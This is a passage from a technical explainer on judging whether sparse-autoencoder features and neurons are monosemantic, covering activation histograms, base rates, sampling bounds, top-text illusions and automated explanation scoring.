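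Asking the same model again is a weak check. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges that gave almost the same verdicts on every run but were badly biased towards answers in a particular position. A panel of models may not help much either if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in panels of Qwen3 models. At 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. For panels of MiniMax models the correlation was about 0.7, so five votes are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

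Even a good score against the right answers may not show that a grader used the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia. In each test, a language model had to decide whether marked tokens fitted a description. The models' balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.838. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, reached 0.979. It worked because the software had cropped the activating texts around their strongest token, which was in the middle 91.3% of the time. (The stored tests don't include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code.)

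In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they probably weren't relying on it. Chen still recommends reporting a grader's score beside the best score that a rule can get without the description. He also tests graders with shuffled descriptions, which is easy to do for a plot. For example, a grader who receives the chess texts with the description "tax law" should give nearly all of them a 0.

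A text may also get a low grade, and so an off-concept colour, because the feature was described badly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a model judge had given a new explanation a score of zero for not matching a feature's existing label. It attributed 43.5% of them to poor existing labels, which another model had written, and 11% to mistakes by the judge.

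When models both write and grade the descriptions, there may be no outside check on either step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a self-referential loop in *DECODE*. Their software compares explanations from three models, scores them with three measures, and recommends features for a person to inspect. They acknowledge that models can agree because they share a bias, so a person should probably also read some texts that every grader agrees on.

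### How many texts are enough?

Even perfect labels leave sampling error. Bricken and colleagues report that all 10 of the random examples above an activation of 6.0 were DNA sequences. If the true share of DNA among those activations is p and the texts are independent, the chance of getting ten out of ten is p¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.74. This result therefore supports a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 74% on the DNA share. A feature with a quarter of its activations above 6.0 on other text would still produce ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

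If all n texts are on-concept, the lower bound on the on-concept share is 0.05^(1/n). Twenty out of twenty gives 86%, and 59 out of 59 gives 95%. In a small sample, a single off-concept text lowers the bound sharply, and nine out of ten gives only 61%.

Roughly 1,000 graded activations, as in Templeton and colleagues' plots, are enough to estimate a feature's overall on-concept share, but not necessarily the share in each bar. If the strongest activations make up 1% of a feature's firings and the sample is random, only about ten of the graded tokens will be strong ones, and the lower bound on their on-concept share will be 74% at best. Automated benchmarks can use even fewer texts per feature. *SAEBench* (2025) tests each description on 14 sequences, ten chosen at random and four sampled in a way that favours the feature's activations. If the feature doesn't activate on the random ones, as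 most features usually don't, a grader who always answers "inactive" will be right on ten of the 14, or 71%.

The 74% bound also assumes that all ten labels are correct. If 13% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect feature would get ten on-concept labels out of ten only about a quarter of the time. With the lenient grader from the table above, a feature with half its strong firings off-concept would also get ten out of ten about a quarter of the time.

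## How does a feature that fires on one concept look different from one that fires on several?

When a feature responds to one concept, that concept's colour fills most of the plot, especially the bars for strong activations, whereas the plot for a feature or neuron that responds to several concepts is divided among their colours. Bricken and colleagues show this contrast in two plots, one for a feature that responds to Arabic script and one for the neuron that behaves most like that feature.

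### The Arabic feature and its closest neuron

Feature A/1/3450 fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Its share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5.

Bricken and colleagues checked that the SAE hadn't just copied a good neuron by looking for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's over about 40 million tokens. This neuron, A/neurons/489, fires on a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic is a small part of its plot, and the sample texts are all in other languages. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model can easily combine languages in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

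They also searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples. They found only one, and its examples were 18 in English, one in Arabic and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction includes many neurons, 27 of them with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest coefficients are negative. Someone who studied this model one neuron at a time would probably never have noticed that the model represents Arabic script.

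The other three features with computed proxies have similarly poor matches among the neurons. The last column gives each feature's correlation with its closest match in a second model.

| Feature | Closest neuron | What that neuron fires on | Correlation with matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 489 | many non-English languages | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 489 | many non-English languages | 0.92 |
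| DNA | 67 | mostly other text, with a sliver of DNA | 0.92 |
| base64 | 470 | base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs | 0.85 |

Bricken and colleagues picked these features because their concepts are easy to score, so the typical feature may be less clean.

### Comparing the share with the base rate

A share of 25% is very high for Arabic script, which has a base rate of 0.13%. The table compares each share with this base rate.

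| Activation | Share Arabic | Share ÷ base rate | Firing rate on Arabic ÷ firing rate on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely active | 25% | 190 | 260 |
| all firings | 81% | 620 | 3,300 |
| above 5 | 98% | 750 | 38,000 |

If the feature fired on random tokens, the third column would be 1 throughout. Even in the weakest range, Arabic is about 190 times as common as it would be by chance, so the feature is clearly related to Arabic there, although three-quarters of the tokens are something else.

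The third column has a ceiling of about 770, because no share can exceed 100%. That is why it hardly changes between 81% and 98%. The last column has no such ceiling. It divides the odds of Arabic among the firings by the odds of Arabic in the corpus:

[share / (1 − share)] ÷ [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

When a concept is common in the corpus, a high share of a feature's firings can fall on it even if the feature isn't specific to it. Suppose 90% of a corpus is in English, and 95% of a feature's firings are on English text. That share is only 1.06 times the base rate, and the feature fires about twice as often on English text as on the same amount of text in other languages. A feature for cooking or football could easily produce these numbers if most of the recipes or match reports were in English.

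The base rate, and so the mix of colours in the plot, also depends on the corpus. If someone plotted the Arabic feature on a sample that was half Arabic script, and the feature responded to each kind of text as before, the odds in the weakest range would be 260 to 1 in favour of Arabic. Arabic would then make up 99.6% of the firings in that range instead of 25%, and the feature would look almost perfectly specific to Arabic. A plot made on a specialised or balanced dataset therefore needs its base rate in the caption, or readers will mistake an effect of the choice of texts for a property of the feature.

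A feature with a ratio far above 1 may still respond to other concepts. If Arabic made up 2% of a neuron's firings, it would be 15 times as common as chance predicts, but the other 98% would still need an explanation. The ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with the concept, and the share measures how much of its activity the concept accounts for.

The same comparison can help with the off-concept firings. The invented chess feature has 200 of them. If Korean text makes up 0.1% of the corpus and these firings fall on random tokens, the expected number on Korean text is 0.2. If 100 of them are on Korean text, that is about 500 times the expected number, and Korean is a second concept. If the 200 look like a random sample of the corpus, they are more likely to be noise. A single percentage for "other" would be the same in both cases.

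### One broad concept or several narrow ones?

Neuron 489 might seem to have one concept after all, "non-English text". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that is recognisable as the same across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. Even a category this broad could meet that definition.

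The size of the Arabic sliver doesn't show whether the neuron responds to one concept or several. Suppose 5% of the corpus is non-English and 0.13% is in Arabic script. A neuron that fired equally on all non-English text, and on nothing else, would respond to one broad category, yet only 2.6% (0.13 ÷ 5) of its firings would be on Arabic script.

A plot with a separate colour for each language would be a better test. A neuron for non-English text should fire rarely on English and on nearly all the other languages, roughly in proportion to how common they are. If it fired on Russian and Korean but not on French, or if it also fired on English recipes, the label "non-English text" would be wrong. The same model has a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, and no reasonable label would cover both.

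A label can also make one concept look like several. The Arabic feature responds to Arabic script, so a plot coloured by language would divide its firings among Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Someone who labelled the feature "Arabic language" would count its firings on Farsi and Urdu as mistakes.

### What the shape of the histogram implies

The shape of a histogram, without its colours, is weak evidence about the number of concepts.

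Many histograms decline smoothly from weak activations to strong ones, like the one for the invented chess feature. A feature that responds to several concepts can also produce this shape, because if the counts for each concept decline smoothly, so does their total. Public dashboards usually don't colour the histogram by concept, so a smooth decline there doesn't show whether the feature responds to one concept or several.

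A single hump can also contain two concepts. Suppose a feature's activations on chess terms form a bell curve centred at 6, and its activations on church terms form an equally large one centred at 4.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined histogram has one hump, because two equal bell curves only produce separate peaks when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Yet a random chess term would have a higher activation than a random church term about 86% of the time.

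Two humps can come from a single concept. A chess feature, for example, might fire at about 6 on the names of pieces and at about 2 on ordinary verbs in reports of games.

A/1/3949 is a real example with two humps. It fires on "pone" in citations such as "pone.0082392", where it stands for the journal PLOS One, and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", the codes for two other PLOS journals. Bricken and colleagues describe the feature as monosemantic in the larger hump. They don't describe the smaller one, but their numbers limit its size. The feature fires on two tokens in 10,000, and they conclude that at least one token in 10,000 is a PLOS abbreviation, so at least half of the firings must be on these abbreviations. For a feature like this, a label for each hump, with the number of tokens in each, is more useful than a single label for the whole plot.

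A second concept may also appear in only one range of activation. Suppose 60 of the 170 tokens in the chess feature's 4-to-6 bar were Korean and the other 110 were chess terms. The overall chess share would fall only from 75% to 68%, which a reader could easily mistake for slightly more noise. But the chess share in that bar would be 65%, compared with 89% in the bar below and 100% in the bar above. Random noise near zero wouldn't produce a dip in the middle of the range, so the sample texts in that bar are the ones to check first.

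### The same feature in a second model

You can find out which parts of a plot belong to the concept by looking for the feature in another model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same dataset from a different random starting point and trained an SAE on it. The closest match to the Arabic feature in the second model is B/1/1334, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens.

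The second feature is more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. So at least some of the off-concept colour in the first feature's weakest bars is avoidable when detecting Arabic script in this kind of model. The correlation of 0.91 gives little information about this range, because strong activations influence a correlation far more than weak ones do.

The median correlation between a feature in A/1 and its best match in the second model's SAE is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is roughly what we would expect if both models learned the same concepts but training combined them in neurons somewhat arbitrarily. The test is limited because the two models have identical architectures and learned from the same text, so a mixture of concepts that helped predict that text could appear in both.

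### Can one neuron keep several concepts in separate ranges?

Some researchers think that a neuron that responds to several concepts may still be readable if each concept has its own range of activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues studied this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), using four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They define a neuron as a single component of a layer's output vector, so its activation can be negative. They recorded activations on labelled texts, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business and technology.

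For each concept, a neuron's values usually formed something close to a bell curve. In the neurons with the largest average activations for a concept, the curves for different concepts often had different centres. Haider and colleagues assign each concept the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the neuron's mean activation on that concept's texts and σ is the standard deviation. This covers nearly 99% of a bell curve.

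In Llama neuron 1525, the texts near the mean for technology were about microprocessors. Those near the top of the range also involved business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and one near the bottom was about genes and marathon runners. These examples fit the theory, but Haider and colleagues had a language model identify the themes after giving it the topic labels and each text's position in the range. The evidence would be stronger if the judge had been blinded.

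The ranges also overlap a great deal, because two concepts with the same σ have separate ranges only if their means are more than 5σ apart. In the earlier example, with chess centred on 6 and church on 4.5, the chess range runs from 3.5 to 8.5 and contains about 84% of the church terms.

The overlap that Haider and colleagues measured varied widely. For BERT on encyclopedia topics, 86% of the comparisons between pairs of concepts had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on emotions, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. They had fine-tuned BERT, but not Llama, to classify texts, so BERT's lower overlap may come partly from that training.

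Haider and colleagues also tested the ranges by setting activations to zero. On news topics in GPT-2, zeroing whole neurons reduced accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target topic and about 16 on the others. Zeroing only the target's range was much more selective, with losses of 85 and 6 points. In Llama, zeroing ranges reduced accuracy by 94 points on the target and 48 on the others, compared with 66 on the others for whole neurons. Because accuracy on the other topics still fell so much, the method didn't isolate one topic. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap keeps them from fully separating the concepts.

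*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron's groups of related tokens as overlapping across activation ranges instead of each having its own range. The tokens within a range become more uniform as activation rises. The Arabic feature has a similar pattern, with a mixture of text at the lowest activations and almost only Arabic at the highest.

A feature that fires on two concepts isn't monosemantic in the usual sense, even if their activation ranges don't overlap. If a feature fired at about 2 on Korean and at about 6 on chess, a reader could use the activation to tell them apart. But an SAE feature has only one direction, so the chess text would contribute three times as much of that direction as the Korean text.

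### Measuring the separation between concepts

Fereidouni and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, turned the idea of separation into a score and used it to compare SAEs with the models they came from. For one neuron or feature and k concepts, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of activations on each concept's texts, f₁ to f_k.
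2. Average these distributions, with equal weight for each concept, to get a mixture M.
3. Subtract the average entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of M. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and this difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Divide by log₂ k, the largest possible value, and take the square root.

The square root makes the score a Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Fereidouni and colleagues average it over all the neurons or features in a layer.

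For example, suppose 80% of a feature's activations on chess texts are high and 20% are low, while on church texts 20% are high and 80% are low. The mixture is half high and half low, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each distribution on its own has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.28. Since log₂ 2 is 1, the score is √0.28, or about 0.53.

Fereidouni and colleagues calculated scores for Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama-8B, using publicly available SAEs for each. Their five datasets covered four parts of speech, four news topics (AG News), six emotions, 14 encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) and seven kinds of named entity. In the table, average density is the share of features active on an average token.

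| Source of activations | Average density | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no SAE | 100% | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, 16k features | 1.7% | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma, 16k features | 0.7% | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, 65k features | 0.3% | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
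| Gemma, 65k features | 0.14% | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek, no SAE | 100% | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek, SAE | – | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scored higher than its base model on every dataset. The differences are larger than they look because the score is a square root. If all concepts are equally common, squaring a feature's score gives the fraction of the information about the concept that its activation provides. For news topics, a neuron with a score of 0.366 provides 13% of that information, and a feature with a score of 0.709 provides 50%.

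Some of the gap may come from how the score treats rare features, though. A feature that fires for only one concept gets a 1, so a feature that fires on a single text always gets a 1, whatever it responds to. A feature that fires on three random texts from four equally common topics gets a 1 by chance one time in 16. Base-model neurons are active on every input, so they can't benefit from this. Among the Gemma SAEs, the one with the lowest average density scored highest on all five datasets, and the one with the highest density scored lowest. Sparser SAEs may have more specific features, but the scoring rule would also raise their scores. Shuffling the concept labels and recalculating the scores would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

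The score also covers only the concepts in the dataset. A feature that fires on tennis and on doping scandals could score 1 on news topics, since both would probably count as sports.

A separate experiment suggests that rare features don't explain all of the advantage of SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept at a time while leaving the others intact, and excluded SAE features that fired on less than 10% of a concept's inputs. One of their methods reduces each activation in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the target concept. On Gemma, this method was more selective with SAE features than with the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched features off completely, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40, which suggests that many of the features still respond to more than one of the concepts.

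Across both models, the separation score correlated at 0.77 with how selectively the partial methods reduced accuracy on a concept. The correlation could be weaker among SAEs alone, because this calculation pools SAEs with base models and SAEs tend to do better on both measures.

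## Is it enough to read the texts that activate the feature most strongly?

It is not enough, because the strongest texts all come from one end of the histogram, and the feature may respond to something quite different in texts from the rest of it. Lists of top texts are still popular because they are short and easy to produce, and many published labels are based only on them.

### What the top of the range leaves out

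In an earlier example, a feature's activations formed two bell curves, one centred at 6 for chess terms and one at 4.5 for church terms, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the feature fires 10,000 times on each kind of term. The twenty strongest activations would then be above about 8.9, which is 2.9 standard deviations above the chess average but 4.4 above the church average. On average, only 0.06 of the twenty would be church terms. About 94% of the time, a reader would see twenty chess terms and call it a chess feature, although half of its firings are on church terms. Even the 200 strongest activations would include only about two church terms.

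Bricken and colleagues describe the same problem in real neurons. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only their top examples, because the other concepts appear at lower activations. They say that earlier studies, including their own, paid too little attention to this.

Top texts also can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pets and a set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, so it looks as good as "pet". But "animal" also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron and so wouldn't be among the top images. One score that includes them is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. This score is 1 for "pet",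 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

### The interpretability illusion

Even a clear pattern in the top texts can disappear when someone searches a different corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model from 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for a special token standing for the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. When they read the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly in each dataset, the neuron seemed to have a different meaning each time.

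| Dataset | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | historical events, with a date at the start |
| Online novels | 198,085 | characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Anyone who had searched only the Quora questions would have had good reason to call it a neuron for song meanings.

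To find out how common this is, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 top-ten sets, but in only 14% of the 29 random sets. This suggests that the patterns in the top sentences were mostly real. However, they didn't carry over between datasets, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

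The researchers also annotated the top sentences for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, because most random directions had one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause is how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the strongest sentences for one direction come from a different place in each dataset. Neighbouring sentences also tend to be alike, so ten sentences from one small region will usually have something in common, whether or not the neuron represents it. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found an average of 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

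The most atypical 1% of the Quora sentences also filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. These sentences can't fully explain the illusion, because it remained when the researchers removed the most atypical 10%.

SAE features are probably less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. Each BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so any dataset will have ten sentences that rank highest, whereas an SAE feature may not fire at all on a dataset that lacks the texts it responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired in 10 million tokens of one text collection, but only 1% never fired when they used the Pile. But a feature that responds to both chess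 and Korean could still look like a pure chess feature on a corpus with no Korean.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Reading texts from the whole activation range also helps, but only if the corpus is varied. When they compared a neuron's top ten texts from each of two datasets, the activation ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, the top ten from the combined datasets would have come entirely from one of them, and the other dataset's pattern would have appeared only at lower activations. Sampling the whole range of the Quora questions alone would not have turned up the historical events.

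### Sampling across the range

Researchers usually address this by drawing texts from each of the activation intervals described earlier, so that the sample includes weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. The method is also used outside language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used ten intervals to examine SAE features in an image-recognition network, and cited the BERT study as the reason for not relying on the images that activate a feature most strongly.

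Bricken and colleagues used intervals for the blinded study mentioned earlier, in which one of them scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. He first formed an interpretation from all the intervals and from the output tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely. Then he gave points for five things:

| Rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
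| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separated in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because one point is available only when the output tokens fit imperfectly. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues consider scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this threshold very subjective.

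The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to be explained by small differences in judgement, but the study has limits. An interval can get at most 11 points without credit for output tokens, so a score of 12 depends partly on those tokens and not only on the activating texts. The single annotator was an author of the paper, and he may sometimes have guessed which units were neurons, since neurons fire on much more text. He also scored only about two and a half of the 11 possible intervals per unit, which is enough to compare features with neurons in general but leaves most of any one feature's range unscored.

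### Explaining and scoring features automatically

Hand scoring is too slow for thousands of features, so Bricken and colleagues also had a language model score them, following a method Bills and colleagues published in 2023. Claude 2 read 49 short texts, with the feature's activations marked, and wrote an explanation of the feature. In a new conversation, it received only the explanation and 60 new texts of nine tokens each, and predicted the activation of every token on a scale from 0 to 9. The score is the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true activations.

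| Source of the texts | For writing the explanation | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest interval | 10 | 6 |
| The other 12 intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

These totals require 13 intervals, but the paper's main text gives 11. The difference is unlikely to have changed the results, but anyone repeating the experiment has to choose which number to use.

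The last group of texts catches explanations that name the right word but miss the context. For example, one feature fires on "the" in writing about machine learning. If the explanation says only "the word 'the'", Claude will wrongly predict activations in every recipe and news story that contains the word, and the explanation's score will fall.

Bills and colleagues tested their explanations on a mixture of top texts and random ones. For a feature that rarely fires, this tests little more than whether the explanation distinguishes strong activations from zero. Suppose a feature fires at about 7 on chess and about 3 on Korean. The top texts are all about chess, and the random texts will rarely contain either, so the explanation "chess" gets a nearly perfect score. Two texts from each activation interval would include some Korean, for which "chess" wrongly predicts zero.

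*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested this kind of weakness more generally. It damaged correct concept labels, either by deleting half of them at random or by adding labels where the concept was absent. A sound scoring method should give the damaged labels a lower score, but only five of the 18 methods passed both tests. Ordinary correlation passed, but correlation on a top-and-random sample failed, so the choice of texts caused the failure, not the formula.

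### Weighting the sample back to true frequencies

When half the texts in a sample come from the activation intervals, the feature fires far more often in the sample than in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues correct for this with importance weighting. They give each token from a random text a weight of 1, and each token from an interval a weight equal to the feature's density multiplied by the share of the feature's firings that fall in that interval.

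The invented chess feature has a density of 0.08%, and 110 of its 800 firings are in the top range. A token from that range gets a weight of 0.0008 × 110/800, or 0.00011. Suppose we test explanations on ten tokens from each of the feature's four ranges and ten random tokens where the feature is inactive. The forty active tokens have a combined weight of 0.008, and the ten inactive tokens have a combined weight of 10. The active tokens make up 80% of the sample but only 0.08% of the total weight, which matches their share of the corpus.

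The table compares three explanations using only their predictions of whether the feature is on or off. The third wrongly predicts that the feature is on for 1% of inactive tokens, and its figures are averages.

| Tokens on which the explanation predicts a firing | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted | Correlation, unweighted | Correlation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 99.92% | undefined | undefined |
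| Only the firings in the top range | 40% | 99.93% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Every firing, and 1% of inactive tokens | 99.8% | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.27 |

The third explanation is almost perfect without weights, but with them it has a lower accuracy than an explanation that never predicts a firing, and a lower correlation than one that misses 86% of the firings. Bricken and colleagues noticed this problem in their own results. Under importance weighting, an explanation can do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and even a low rate of false alarms lowers the score a lot. They give a score of zero to any explanation whose predictions are all the same, but one that predicts a few firings and zero everywhere else can still score well. Many of their features scored close to zero after weighting, while neurons, which fire more often on random text, were less affected.

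The weighted numbers still describe the corpus correctly. In a million tokens, the third explanation would match about 10,800, but the feature would fire on only 800 of those, which is about 12 false matches for each correct one. That matters for predicting where the feature fires. The unweighted score is more useful for checking whether the explanation covers the whole activation range, so it makes sense to report both.

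Weighting a sample works better when the sample includes the cases that affect the score most. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and a concept over an entire image dataset, which would have cost about $600 in human labels per explanation. They used a cheap image model to estimate whether each image showed the concept, and chose images mainly by the product of this estimate and the neuron's activation, after subtracting the average from each. Then they weighted the chosen images to correct for the uneven sampling. This method reached a similar error to uniform sampling with about a thirtieth as many labels. Choosing images by activation alone did worse, but was still much better than uniform sampling.

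### Which texts should the explainer read?

The sample also affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B explain more than 500 features from 40 activating texts each. They drew the texts from the top of the range, at random from all the firings, or evenly from ten groups with equal numbers of firings. They scored each explanation by having a language model, in a separate run, use it to tell 100 activating texts, ten from each group, from 100 others.

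Explanations based on top texts were less accurate on average than the others. They were better at rejecting texts that didn't activate the feature, but missed more of the texts that activated it weakly. The other explanations also became less accurate as activations weakened, but the drop was less steep. A test that used only top texts, as many did at the time, wouldn't have shown this difference.

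Random sampling and the ten equal groups gave very similar results, as one would expect, since both represent each activation strength in proportion to how often it occurs. Equal-width intervals overrepresent strong activations.

A wider sample isn't always better, as two of their features show. The accuracies are for judging whether marked tokens fit the explanation.

| Feature | Explanation from top texts | Accuracy | Explanation from the whole range | Accuracy |
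|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | buffers that separate or protect things | 0.80 | buffers and cushions, but also "buff" and the television character Buffy | 0.95 |
| Food | food and eating, often leftovers | 0.89 | tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 |

The top texts showed only part of what the first feature responds to. For the second feature, the weaker texts apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the top texts, and the explainer instead described grammar that fits almost any sentence. This way of scoring also has the opposite bias to importance weighting. Because half of the test texts activate the feature, false alarms on 1% of inactive texts would reduce the accuracy by only half a percentage point.

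One response to the food problem is to split a mixed set of texts into groups and explain each group separately. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an earlier method for vision models that divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and explains each one. *Circuit Insights* (2025) draws texts from the whole range and groups them by which parts of the model produced the activation, so two concepts that activate a feature equally strongly can end up in different groups. If the chess feature also fired at 5 on Korean, this method might separate the two, which dividing the range into intervals couldn't do.

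*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature five descriptions. The best description per feature outscored the competing methods in every comparison, but picking the best of five gives PRISM a built-in advantage. If each description independently had a 20% chance of a high score, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of the five got one. The paper scores descriptions by AUC (how well activations separate texts that fit the description from other texts) and by the difference in average activation between the two groups. Both measures are among those that failed the damaged-label tests.

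Another response is to write new texts and see whether the feature fires on them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a system in which a language model proposes several competing explanations and tests them with prompts written for the purpose. They report that this gives better explanations than a single reading of activating texts, both on models from the Gemma 2 family and on neurons in another type of model. For the chess feature, such a system could write one sentence about a bishop in a cathedral and one about a bishop on a board, so the corpus sample wouldn't need to contain both.

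Texts that don't activate the feature can also be part of the explanation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares several ways of explaining an image feature to GPT-5.6-Terra, which then predicts which of two new images activates the feature more. One explanation consists of only the images with the highest activations, and another adds the images with the lowest. Most SAE features don't activate on most images, so the lowest ones will often be arbitrary images without the concept. For the chess feature, a sentence that uses chess words in another sense, such as "The bishop resigned after the scandal", would probably help the explainer more than a random sentence about the weather.

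## Should the plot count tokens or weigh them by strength?

Counting tokens shows how often a feature's firings are on-concept. Weighting each token by its activation estimates how much of the feature's effect on the model comes from on-concept text. The two figures can differ greatly because most features fire weakly much more often than strongly.

### The curve detector

Neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, seems to detect curves at one orientation. In 2020, researchers made an early and unusually detailed set of activation plots for it. Like an SAE feature, the neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through a ReLU. The total averages about −200, and the neuron fires in 11% of cases, over a hundred times as often as the invented chess feature. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in strength reduces the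 number of cases by the same factor.

One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The team drew the same number of images from each 100-unit bin of the activation range.

| Label | What the image shows |
|---|---|
| Curve | a curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation, across most of the image |
| Imperfect curve | a similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat or broken by an angle |
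| Opposing curve | a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |
| Unrelated | no curve |

When the researchers plotted the share of each label at each activation level, the labels separated cleanly, and the neuron was highly selective for curves when it fired strongly. But this plot, like the equal-height bars described earlier, doesn't show how rare each level is. In a plot of probability density, where common levels take up more space, the strong activations were too rare to see. Someone who saw only the density plot could reasonably doubt that 3b:379 is a curve detector.

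The researchers then weighted each level by its activation. In the resulting expected-value plot, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. They call this a conservative measure because strong activations may matter even more than the weighting implies. For example, a max-pooling step keeps only the highest value in each small area of the image, so weaker activations there are discarded.

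The other 45% is a lot for a neuron that supposedly detects only curves. The researchers think it comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They checked with attribution images, which show what part of a picture activated the neuron, and found subtle curves in many pictures without a curve label. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had also started to see afterimages, so he couldn't always tell a faint curve from an illusion. This explanation is plausible, but the attribution images depend on the neuron itself, so they aren't an independent check. New labels from a second blinded labeller would be stronger evidence.

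The researchers also tested the neuron on curves they had drawn, some of which produced activations 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Gorton later used drawn curves to compare SAE features from InceptionV1 with its curve neurons. Drawn curves make up for the shortage of strong firings, but they can't show how common such firings are in ordinary images, and both the density plot and the expected-value plot depend on that frequency.

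In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They labelled about 650 images and plotted the share with each label at different activation levels. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. Finding enough images for the most extreme bins requires searching millions, so the 90% figure applies to only a tiny fraction of the neuron's firings.

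The Trump neuron also fires more weakly for people close to him, such as Mike Pence. One researcher noticed that some neurons change distinctly between medium and strong activations. A single percentage, whether counted or weighted, would hide such a change, so the plot of shares is still useful.

### How weighting changes the numbers

In an expected-value plot, the height of each bar is

a · p(a)

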